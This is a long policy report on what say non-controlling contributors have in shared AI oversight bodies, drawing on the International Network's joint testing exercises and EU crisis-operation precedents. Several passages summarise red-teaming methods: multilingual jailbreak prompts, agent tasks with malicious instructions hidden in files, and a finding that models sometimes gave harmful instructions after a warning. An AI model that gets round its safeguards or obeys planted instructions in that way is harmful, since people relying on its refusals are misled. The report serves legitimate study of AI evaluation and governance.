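# What say non-controlling contributors have in shared AI oversight

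## Contributors, controlling parties and the decisions between them

An AI oversight arrangement is a standing agreement under which several parties jointly test, monitor or verify AI systems or their developers. A controlling party can make or block the arrangement's strategic decisions, such as which models to test and what to do about a model that fails. A contributor supplies resources without that power. Military coalitions, treaty bodies and shared laboratories have long had to decide how much say to give such contributors, and AI oversight arrangements are beginning to face the same problem.

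Suppose that two states, each home to leading AI developers, set up and control a body to verify that neither side trains or deploys models beyond agreed limits. Neither trusts the other to house the tests, so a third state hosts the computing cluster that runs them. A fourth state seconds, or lends, evaluators who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. A hospital network supplies patient records, from which the evaluators build tests of how a model behaves in medical use. All three contributions are in kind, meaning things or people instead of money.

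The body is hypothetical, but researchers have proposed most of its parts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, describes a data centre in a neutral third state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training. Governments have gone less far. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the US Treasury Secretary described talks between the two countries meant to share testing practices and open a channel for reporting serious incidents, which is well short of a joint verification body.

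### What each contribution does

AI tests run on compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, and the amount used affects the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With a lower limit, the same models would have looked less capable than they were. Longer tasks also need far more tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task.

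Such testing is expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 test runs of nine models for one public leaderboard cost about $40,000, and argues that cost now changes who can evaluate AI at all. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed technical standard for testing AI agents, lists human expertise as a constraint alongside money and chips.

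The seconded evaluators bring that expertise. They choose what to test, write the tasks and interpret the results, including whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because its budget ran out. Technical work on verification tends to begin after they have finished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, takes a suite of evaluations as given and examines how to show that models, data and code comply. The outcome then depends on how good the suite is. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by tying the checking side's confidence to its belief that its own tests would catch a violation.

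Data makes the tests realistic. A model that does well on examination questions may still mishandle a real patient record with missing entries and contradictory notes. Extra computing power is a poor substitute for good cases in medicine. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model reached its best score within the standard budget, and that more compute helped little on tasks where feedback was missing or late. This only loosely suggests that in medicine the hospital's records would limit what the body could find out sooner than the host's chips would, because AISI was measuring the models and not the quality of the test.

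### Replacement, withdrawal, secrets and learning

A contributor's bargaining position depends first on how easily the controlling parties could replace what it gives. Compute looks hardest to replace, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips and that few firms have the computing power to develop frontier models. But a cluster that only runs tests does not need to match one that trains models. Harack and colleagues think hosting a test cluster gives a country little if any diplomatic power, and add that having several sites in different countries would stop any single host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown. That argument is persuasive once the spare sites exist. Until then, a building with hardware that both controlling parties have inspected and trust is scarce, and they concede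 that such a building faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

Independent evaluators are scarce too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe many assessor organisations as small and at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. Some of their technical talent may also come from those companies. A state that can lend skilled people without such ties could therefore make a useful contribution. The arms-control record is less encouraging for such a state. *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while treaty bodies provided the inspectors in 26% and existing outside bodies in 21%. Two controlling states with enough inspectors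 of their own would therefore have ample precedent for using only those inspectors.

The hospital network is replaceable in principle, since other hospitals keep similar records. It is harder to replace if no other collection includes its patients or their language, or if the body needs new cases after developers have seen the old ones.

The contributors rank differently by how quickly they can withdraw. A host can act almost at once. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls compute "excludable" because its owner can physically restrict access to it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Harack and colleagues note that a host state can limit which people and equipment reach the site, and can seize it by force even when foreign guards protect it. A seconding state can recall its evaluators, but the tests they have written remain. The hospital has the least control once it has handed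 over a copy of its records, because it can stop sending new ones but cannot be sure of getting the old ones back.

Access to the models is a further input, which none of the three contributors controls. Even evaluators who are hard to replace cannot work without it, and a recent episode shows how quickly it can disappear. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported on 25 September that Washington wanted its own review before British evaluators tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models. Little more than two weeks later, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request to the developers, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expected the tests to go ahead, but said in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release,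 Reversing Trump Policy* that those who rely on another's technology "have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The secrets at risk may belong to someone other than the contributor. At the cluster, they belong mostly to the developers and the controlling states, whose models and tests pass through foreign territory where the host could monitor signals leaving the building. The host faces a different risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to disrupt an economy or harm a rival. Seconded evaluators could reveal their home state's testing methods, and the hospital could reveal its patients' private information.

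Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, reduces some of these risks. The owner of a model and the owner of a test set first agree on code that both can review. The chip then runs the code on the private model and test set, and each side learns only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that this protection is unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker, an important limitation when the parties are states.

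Contributors that supply evaluators are best placed to learn from contributing, because evaluators have to see a result to interpret it. Controlling parties therefore have a reason to restrict what evaluators take home. Harack and colleagues discuss human assessors who would step in when automated tests cannot settle a dispute, and who might have to accept a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI firm. At the extreme, the assessors would live for years at a site with no outside connections, which the researchers consider unworkable in most circumstances. Either rule would also reduce the benefit to a state that hoped to get experienced staff back.

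The host learns far less. In the neutral data centre that the same study proposes, results go to the state under inspection and the party checking it. The hospital finds out how models treated its cases only if the controlling parties choose to tell it. More open projects can offer contributors more. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of AI test results, offers benchmark creators visibility in later use of their work and gives researchers data they could not otherwise get. A body that guards state secrets would find it hard to offer the same.

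### Strategic and operational decisions

A strategic decision settles the arrangement's mandate, thresholds, targets or membership, how it responds to findings, or whether it ends. One example is setting the amount of training computation above which a developer must accept inspection. Another is choosing between a private warning, a public report and a demand to stop deployment when a model shows a dangerous capability.

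An operational decision settles how to carry out an agreed task from day to day. The body's staff might decide which of the models already on the list to run first, or when to replace a failed chip. Harack and colleagues would have an inspector from the checking side watch even a chip replacement, in case it compromises hardware that both sides have verified.

AI projects already divide decisions this way internally. In *Every Eval Ever*, adding a record is routine, but changing the format that all records follow requires a structured proposal and community review. People who contribute results can take part, but core maintainers have the final word on contested decisions. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), which deals with governance within companies, assigns engineering and product teams to produce evidence, functions such as internal audit to check it, and boards or governance committees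 to set thresholds. This separation is meant to prevent any one group from gaining too much authority. Neither scheme was built for rival states, so they are better evidence that decisions can be divided than of who should make which ones.

The line is also less firm than the definitions suggest. The controlling parties could leave a test's token budget to staff or even to the host because it looks like a technical setting, but in AISI's trial a cap below 30 million tokens would have made every model fail. If the controlling parties had agreed to act only against models that pass, whoever set the cap would have decided in practice whether they ever acted. A contributor confined to operational decisions may have more influence than its formal role indicates.

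### Five roles, from informed to able to block

A contributor can hold any of five roles in a decision, and may hold different roles in different decisions. The table lists the roles from least to most formal power.

| Role | What the contributor does | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Receives news of the decision | Nothing | The decision, or its timing |
| Consulted | Gives its view before or after the decision | Nothing, though its objections may persuade others | A decision that the controlling parties still want |
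| Associated | Formally states that it joins a decision the controlling parties have taken | The use of its own name in support | The decision itself |
| Voting | Casts a vote that counts towards the result | A decision that falls short of the required votes without it | A decision that the others can carry alone |
| Able to block | Refuses a consent that the decision requires | Any decision that the right covers | Decisions outside that right |

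Consultation varies greatly in strength. In its fuller form, decision-shaping, the contributor helps discuss and draft a decision that others then make. It can change the wording and sometimes the substance, but it cannot prevent adoption. Publicity can add some pressure even without a vote. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would read AI organisations' answers about who controls them and judge whether the answers hold up. Its power would be "not to stop, but to make going ahead without an answer visible". A consulted contributor with a right to publish its objections would have much the same power.

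Votes can also be weighted, so that they count for more or less according to some measure, such as money or resources supplied. The quota is the share or number of votes that a decision needs. A blocking minority is a set of votes large enough to keep a decision from reaching the quota. With a quota of 70%, a contributor with 10% of the votes cannot block a decision alone, but it can do so with others if together they hold more than 30%. A reserved seat is a place on a governing body kept for parties that meet a stated criterion, and it may come with a vote or only with a right to speak.

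At the top of the table, the distinction between contributors and controlling parties becomes less clear. A contributor becomes a controlling party if it can block the arrangement's strategic decisions in general, but not if it can block only a particular use of its own records or site. Such power can come from technical design as well as from formal rules. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which hardware runs only with a digital licence that several parties must jointly sign. If every signature is required, they note, "all key holders are implicitly veto holders".

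Withholding an input is different from blocking a decision. A host that cuts the power stops the tests at its site, but it does not stop the controlling parties from raising a threshold or admitting a new member, and they may respond by moving the cluster.

### Whether to give a say, and how

The first question is whether contributors should have a say in strategic decisions at all and, if so, which contributors in which decisions. A separate question is what mechanism could give them a say that makes a difference. A person might think that the hospital network deserves a hearing on any new use of its records and still doubt that a right of consultation would protect it. A mechanism might also work well but give a say to a party with no good claim to one.

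Little of the literature on AI addresses either question directly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes close to the first question when it warns of verification infrastructure that the Global South "can use but cannot govern". But its concern is countries that use the system, and a claim based on supplying part of it needs a further argument. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the core powers and decisions of an international body as subjects for future work. Later technical studies mostly do not address these questions either. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board treats the political challenges of its reporting scheme as beyond the scope of its brief.

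Politicians have not filled the gap. In September 2026, 22 leaders called on UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the statement creates no agency and leaves the details to negotiation, and neither the United States nor China is among its signatories. Working arrangements exist, such as the ten-member evaluation network described in DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, but their record is short.

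Most of the evidence therefore comes from military operations, treaty bodies and shared scientific facilities, where contributors have bargained over their say for decades. This evidence applies to AI oversight to varying degrees. A state that sends troops to an operation under another's command risks its soldiers' lives, which gives it a claim that a supplier of computing time can hardly match. Members of a shared laboratory get research time for their money, whereas a hospital that supplies its records may get nothing back, not even the results.

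## Who contributes and who decides in AI oversight today

Nine countries and the European Union test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), and their reports show who supplied what and who made the decisions. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each member takes part through an AI safety institute or a similar government office.

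The members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations. They changed the Network's name in December 2025, when the UK also became coordinator. DSIT, Britain's technology department, attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not say which members had asked for it.

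### How members agree on methods

Much of the Network's work is advice on how to test AI. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the practices members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and allow for differences between languages and cultures. A separate list covers questions the members could not settle, such as how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be.

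This procedure gives an objector some protection because a disputed practice can stay off the agreed list. UK AISI does not explain how many objections that takes. The procedure does little to help a member that wants a practice the others do not.

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage. The Network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US standards agency. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which represents the United States in the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the emerging consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". NIST also said openly that CAISI takes part to advance American interests and values. Britain, as coordinator, committed to leading the work of turning the members' discussions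 into guidance.

Other members have published under their own names. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists a Singaporean paper on testing whole AI systems, a Canadian one on what evaluators should disclose, and a French one on what to prioritize when resources are short. A member can therefore argue its case in public without first persuading the group. UK AISI presents these papers as responses to open questions, a lower status than agreed guidance.

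The guide covers only automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out tests of AI agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so others must decide when a result should lead a government or a developer to act.

### Who led the joint tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what every member did in the Network's three published joint exercises. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, money and access to models that the test needs. It divides design authority into framework authority, the power to choose the harms, measures and scoring rules, and content authority, the power to add tasks, data or languages within that framework. A member that writes test questions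 has content authority, but it may need another member to run them.

The table counts the exercises in which each member held each role. The members that ran models most often are listed first. New parts include tasks, tools and measures.

| Member | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts | Any recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
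| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A zero means only that the researchers found no record of the role. The reports may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a "proof-of-concept". They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The US institute ran a benchmark in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but the network did not name them in its report, so Adan and colleagues could not record what they did.

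Singapore led the multilingual part of the second exercise, in February 2025, with Japan as co-lead. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The organisers assembled 699 English prompts from public datasets to test safeguards against privacy breaches, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property violations and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules. The institutes translated the prompts or checked machine translations. Singapore then put the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, which others can download and run. A third model graded the answers, and people at each institute checked the grades in their own languages, using a guide and a metrics calculator that Singapore had written.

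Vij and colleagues say the ten languages were chosen to include both well-resourced and less-resourced languages, and because the institutes had fluent speakers available. A member could therefore widen the test by having staff who spoke another language. That influence did not extend to the choice of models or measures, in which Adan and colleagues found no role for Kenya.

People checked the judge model's grades, and when a person's grade differed from the model's, the published score followed the person's. Kenya's annotators therefore made the final decision on whether a Kiswahili (Swahili) answer was acceptable, although others had set the categories and guide they used.

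In the exercise, safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than those in English, and every language scored within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Kiswahili and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. Someone who could not read the language might have mistaken the warning for a refusal.

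The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan a course of action and use software tools to carry it out. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a leader. The United States did not take part.

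*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks openly asked for harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read, and a third group looked innocent but could lead to an unsafe mistake, such as sending private information to the wrong person. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them. Singapore ran the main tests, supplied the annotation guides and led the analysis. To pass, an agent had to behave safely, and it could also fail by refusing an innocent request. Across the languages, one agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%.

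Members shared the technical work more widely in the UK's part of the exercise. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same baseline tests on two models, and each then varied settings such as the amount of text an agent could process. Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU AI Office analysed the transcripts. The work exposed weaknesses in both the agents and the tests. UK AISI reports that the models encountered faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may have understated the models' abilities. A member that only reads transcripts can find such faults and so have some influence over how much others trust a result.

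Wealth does not fully explain who ran models. Canada, a high-income country, has no recorded run in any exercise and was in a similar position to Kenya. Adan and colleagues conclude that how joint testing is organised matters as well as national resources. They add that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement. Four non-leading members contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and Kenya still stands out as the only one of them that did not run models.

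### What a participant can do when it disagrees

Participants changed some of the rules by discussion, a form of decision-shaping. During the second exercise, they argued about borderline answers, and the organisers added a "not applicable" category. Because of feedback from that round, Singapore kept the judge models' grades off the main annotation sheet in the third exercise so that they would not influence people. Australia and France proposed further measures.

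France went further and ran the complete benchmark on a model it hosted itself, with different instructions for the judge models. Under the original instructions, the judges first identified what kind of task an agent had faced and then graded the agent's conduct. France considered the first step unnecessary because the testers already knew the kind of task. It also added a question about failed tools. Seah and colleagues discuss the lessons for method but exclude the French results, and South Korea's own variations, from the main safety findings. A participant with its own hardware could thus show that another method worked but could not change those findings.

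Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests of either exercise. This may matter less for the multilingual tests. The models were open-weight and the datasets are public, so Kenya could have repeated the work without permission if it had the computing power and staff. However, one of the two agents in the third exercise was a closed model, so repeating that exercise would depend on the model's developer continuing to offer access.

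Lack of control may also affect accuracy. In the third exercise, the judge models disagreed with people in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the Network, and Kenya did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues point out that those best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the instruments, but accept that their records cannot show that this caused the errors. The second exercise is a reason for caution about such a link, because the judge model disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan was a co-lead.

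The same researchers propose that each participant should lead work on at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring. Each should also have direct access to models and computing power, on written terms that last several years, and be free to publish separately and keep using what it helped to build. These terms would let a participant test disputed results itself, but would not give it a vote on the Network's mandate or membership.

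A participant can also stay away, but there is little sign that this brings influence. The third exercise went ahead without the United States, and UK AISI called it the largest that members had run. One absence, which the published accounts do not explain, is weak evidence, but it suggests that the exercises can continue without a major member.

No participant could use these exercises to hold back a model. The first two tested models that their developers had already released, and the reports on the second and third did not match scores to named models. Those reports presented the methods, more than the scores, as the main result. All this probably made cooperation easier, since no developer or government had much to lose from a bad score. Members of an arrangement that could demand a halt to deployment would have stronger reasons to fight over the scoring rules, so the Network's record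 of cooperation is weak evidence of how they would behave there.

### Suppliers of data and users of borrowed computing

The earlier hospital network example has a close parallel in medical research. Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. One, led from Barcelona, studied AI that reads fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied scans from 120 patients. The Barcelona team trained its model on Spanish data, adapted it with a few local cases and tested it on the African scans. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the paper records no African role in the design or analysis.

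The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so hardware was not the obstacle. Adan and colleagues attribute the division of work to expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. A hospital that wanted more say would therefore gain little from computing power alone. It would also need people who could design and analyse a test, and an agreement that let them do so. Because the study was a research collaboration and not an oversight arrangement, it is better evidence of what data suppliers have accepted elsewhere than of what they could obtain from governments.

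Some African teams had the opposite problem. Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, a benchmark that tests models on science questions and truthfulness in six African languages. It ran the tests through companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI, whose models it was testing. The team published independently, but the providers could have ended its access, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. None of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed offered long-term access with automatic renewal.

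South African universities avoided much of this dependence in SAfriSenti, a project that classified sentiment in tweets. They used their own computers and paid for extra cloud capacity, and volunteers labelled the data. Adan and colleagues rated the team's independence as high, although its reliance on volunteers limited the scale of the work. In their sample, no team that controlled only the design rose above partial independence. They warn that this pattern follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test. The comparison is therefore more useful for describing how teams lose or keep control than for measuring how much each resource matters.

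### Britain's access to American models

Britain coordinates the Network and helped to lead all three exercises, but its own institute, which supplies expertise, depends on developers for access to the most advanced models. It gets this access before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026, the actions of two American companies and the US government showed how much the arrangement relied on their goodwill.

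Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that this was the first time the company had left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing before a release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He also wrote that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

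On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies for a US review before any British tests. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and claimed that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately.

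It is not entirely clear from the accounts how far the block extended. Mint treats Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 as compliance with the White House request, while ITPro describes it as a separate, earlier setback. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The official's claim of a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with the British tests of Astra, unless American reviewers had already finished with that model. If they had, Washington was controlling the order of testing rather than imposing a permanent ban. Even a delay can do damage, because a test that starts after launch cannot change the decision to release.

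Britain responded with diplomacy. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. In a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described weeks of work with the US government and the developers "to retain access". The contacts included a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland and discussions at the UN General Assembly in New York. NDTV Profit cites the Telegraph's report that Narayan had lobbied for Washington's reversal.

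The terms are much less clear than the announcement. Narayan attributed his confidence in future testing to conversations he had held, but this does not establish whether American authorities will still go first or whether they promised not to intervene again. The only new model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, came from Google, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Its presence at the institute therefore does not prove that the other two companies' new models had arrived.

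The institute's resources did not protect its access either. Business Standard describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and it had experienced staff and an established relationship with both companies. But the US government wanted its own review and so had less immediate need of a British one, and the institute could hardly gain leverage by threatening to stop testing. Britain recovered access through ministers and personal contacts. A smaller state that lent evaluators on similar voluntary terms might not be able to use those channels.

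## Consultation without a vote in EU and UN operations

Britain's AI institute has relied on goodwill for its access to American models, whereas states that send people to European Union or United Nations operations are consulted under agreed procedures. Neither organisation gives these contributors a vote. The procedures have been in use for more than twenty years, long enough to show what consultation can achieve without a vote.

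The EU runs operations abroad under its Common Security and Defence Policy. Some train soldiers or advise police forces, while others, such as the anti-piracy mission Operation Atalanta off the Horn of Africa, may use force. According to the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Brexit* (2018), about 45 non-member states had contributed to these operations by 2018. In April of that year, non-member states supplied 288 of the some 4,000 people involved. Turkey supplied 160 of them, all to Operation Althea, the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia. Most of the other contributors sent fewer than 20 each.

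### How a non-member joins an EU operation

A non-member usually signs a framework participation agreement, which sets general terms for any operation it may later join. About 18 states had one in 2018. A state can also sign an agreement for a single mission, as Switzerland did several times. The House of Lords European Union Committee used South Korea's 2014 agreement as its model of the usual terms.

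When the EU considers a new operation, member states first draft a concept of operations, which sets out the general approach, and then a detailed operation plan. South Korea has no seat in the committees that do this work. Member states then offer people and equipment at a conference. The EU invites states with framework agreements only after this conference, mostly to fill the gaps. Major General Charlie Stickland, who commanded Operation Atalanta, told the Lords that non-members had "second choice of vacancies".

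With the invitation, the EU shares its assessments and its information about the operation. South Korea can then propose a contribution, which the EU may accept or refuse. To join, South Korea must also associate itself with the decisions on the operation taken by the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers meet. Non-member states can normally choose whether to add their names to a Council decision, but South Korea can't reject these decisions and still take part.

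South Korea then transfers operational and tactical control of its forces to the EU commander but keeps some authority over them. In its agreement with Switzerland on a civilian mission in Mali, the European Union (2016) accepted that Swiss personnel would stay under the "full command" of their own authorities, while an EU commander took operational control. The EU commander directs the work, but the home government can still forbid its people to do a task or bring them home.

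Once the EU has accepted a contribution, its Political and Security Committee, made up of member states' ambassadors, sets up a Committee of Contributors for the operation. All member states and contributing non-members belong to it. The EU's foreign policy chief or a representative chairs it, and any member can ask for an emergency meeting. The committee discusses "all problems relating to" the operation's day-to-day management, and the ambassadors should take account of its views.

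The agreement gives a contributor "the same rights and obligations in terms of day-to-day management" as member states, but its participation is "without prejudice to the decision-making autonomy of the Union". A non-member therefore has the same standing as France or Germany in operational decisions but no part in strategic ones. The EU must consult the contributor on ending a civilian mission, but it makes the decision alone.

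The EU is more generous with money. Contributors pay for their own people and in principle also owe a share of the operation's common costs, but the EU can waive that share if it considers the contribution significant. Angus Lapsley, a Foreign Office official, told the Lords that the EU had always waived it for military operations, because a state that offered a few people would hardly want a bill for 10 or 15% of the total. The EU has thus given up revenue to attract contributors without giving up any control. The waiver also makes it harder for contributors to claim a say over the common funds, since they haven't paid into them.

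### The Lords inquiry

The Lords took evidence between January and March 2018, when Britain was preparing to leave the EU. The British government wanted to take part in "mandate development and detailed operational planning" after it left, but existing agreements gave non-members no part in either.

The House of Lords European Union Committee concluded that the Committee of Contributors "does not work well". According to Lapsley, its founders had expected senior representatives to meet and give real guidance on how to run missions. Ten years later the model had "rather withered on the vine", and most member states did not take the meetings very seriously. Some non-members had begun to doubt whether they wanted to join missions at all. Pierre Vimont, a former senior EU diplomat, said that in decision-shaping, non-members give their opinion and exchange ideas with the member states, then "leave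 the room" while the members decide.

Lapsley worked for a government that wanted better terms, so he had a reason to dwell on the committee's faults. Other witnesses were more positive. Lord Ricketts, a former British national security adviser, called the arrangements for continuing consultation "not a bad point of departure". Vimont said that the United States, Norway and Georgia were among the countries "knocking at the door" to take part in EU missions. Their eagerness is weak evidence that they value the consultations, because states join for many reasons. Candidates for EU membership want to show solidarity, for example, and some armed forces want experience of peace enforcement.

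Contributors seem to have gained more from staff posts than from the committee. A state that sends enough people to a military operation can usually place officers in its headquarters, where they see plans and reports as they come in. Stickland said such officers joined the planning team in Operation Atalanta. Filip Ejdus, an academic who gave evidence on the EU's police and justice mission in Kosovo, said the mission gave staff from Norway, Turkey and elsewhere full access and treated them like staff from member states.

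The United States probably had more influence in Kosovo than any other non-member. An American served as assistant to the head of mission. This was not a management post, but another academic witness, An Jacobs, pointed out that the assistant knew everything that went in and out of that office. Americans also headed the mission's police department. Ejdus added that Washington also influenced the mission from outside, which few contributors could match. Lapsley still thought the United States had at first expected a larger role than it got.

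No rule bars non-members from leading a mission, but Ejdus described an understanding that none of them would provide its head. Their staff officers also work on a plan that member states have already approved. These officers can improve how the operation carries out its mandate, and they may warn their own governments early about problems, but they can't reopen the mandate.

Britain's record as an EU member suggests that membership gives a country much more say than the size of its contribution does. Britain supplied only 2.3% of the personnel that member states sent, and Lord Ricketts said that other members "think we are slackers". But member states agreed missions by consensus, so Britain helped to shape each mandate and could have blocked any mission. Turkey, the second-largest contributor to Operation Althea, had no such power in the EU.

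The Lords also did not expect Britain's military strength to win it much better terms after Brexit. Most EU missions are small and undemanding, so advanced forces do not necessarily bring leverage. For AI oversight, this suggests that a contributor should ask what the body lacks, because a state with excellent evaluators may have little bargaining power if the body needs only routine tests.

### Turkey's lost role

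Before the EU began its own missions, Turkey had contributed under a different arrangement to those of the Western European Union, a separate defence organisation many of whose tasks the EU later took over. Anand Menon, a professor of European politics, told the House of Lords European Union Committee that Turkey was "absolutely appalled" by the role the EU then offered to non-members and felt "maltreated". He said the EU's message was that others could join in once it had decided. This is Menon's account, and no Turkish official gave evidence to support it.

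Turkey still became by far the largest non-member contributor, but that does not prove it had accepted the EU's terms. Operation Althea is unusual because the EU runs it through the command structure of NATO, to which Turkey belongs. Lapsley said this gave Turkey a high degree of understanding of the operation and access to it. A contributor can more easily accept a weak right of consultation when it has a seat in another body involved in the operation.

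### The EU's terms since 2018

In January 2021, the EU's military advisers, the EU Military Committee, proposed involving non-members sooner through an informal "Partners Consultative Mechanism" (Gessant, *EU Military Committee recommends developing methodology for participation of non-Member States*). The EU would tell selected partners at an early stage how it was approaching a conflict in which it might intervene. Partners would need a framework agreement, an agreement on protecting secret information, and good relations with member states.

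This was advice to member states, not a decision. It would have given partners early information more than early influence, since the committee did not suggest that they help write a mandate. The committee wanted to limit how much each non-member could contribute, and how much they all could contribute together, so that the EU would keep "ownership" of each operation. It evidently saw that an operation can come to depend on a large contributor, whatever that contributor's formal rights.

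Britain's current terms are close to those its government had hoped to improve. In the UK government's *Security and defence partnership between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2025), Britain agreed to "consider" joining EU missions when invited. RUSI's *Restoring Factory Settings* notes that this does not commit Britain to deploy anyone. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, called the partnership largely a declaration of intent. The partnership provides for talks on foreign and security policy every six months, and the EU's foreign policy chief may invite Britain to high-level meetings. Britain can use these to raise a concern before the EU plans a mission, but the EU decides when to invite it.

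A framework agreement between the EU and the UK followed in 2026. In July, member states dealt with the mandate for talks, which covered civilian operations only (Council of the EU, *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations with the United Kingdom*, 2026). The two sides announced at a summit on 20 November that they had finished negotiating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough*. António Costa, President of the European Council, said that Britain would be able to take part in civilian missions more regularly (Anews, *EU, UK agree on deeper security cooperation*, 2026).

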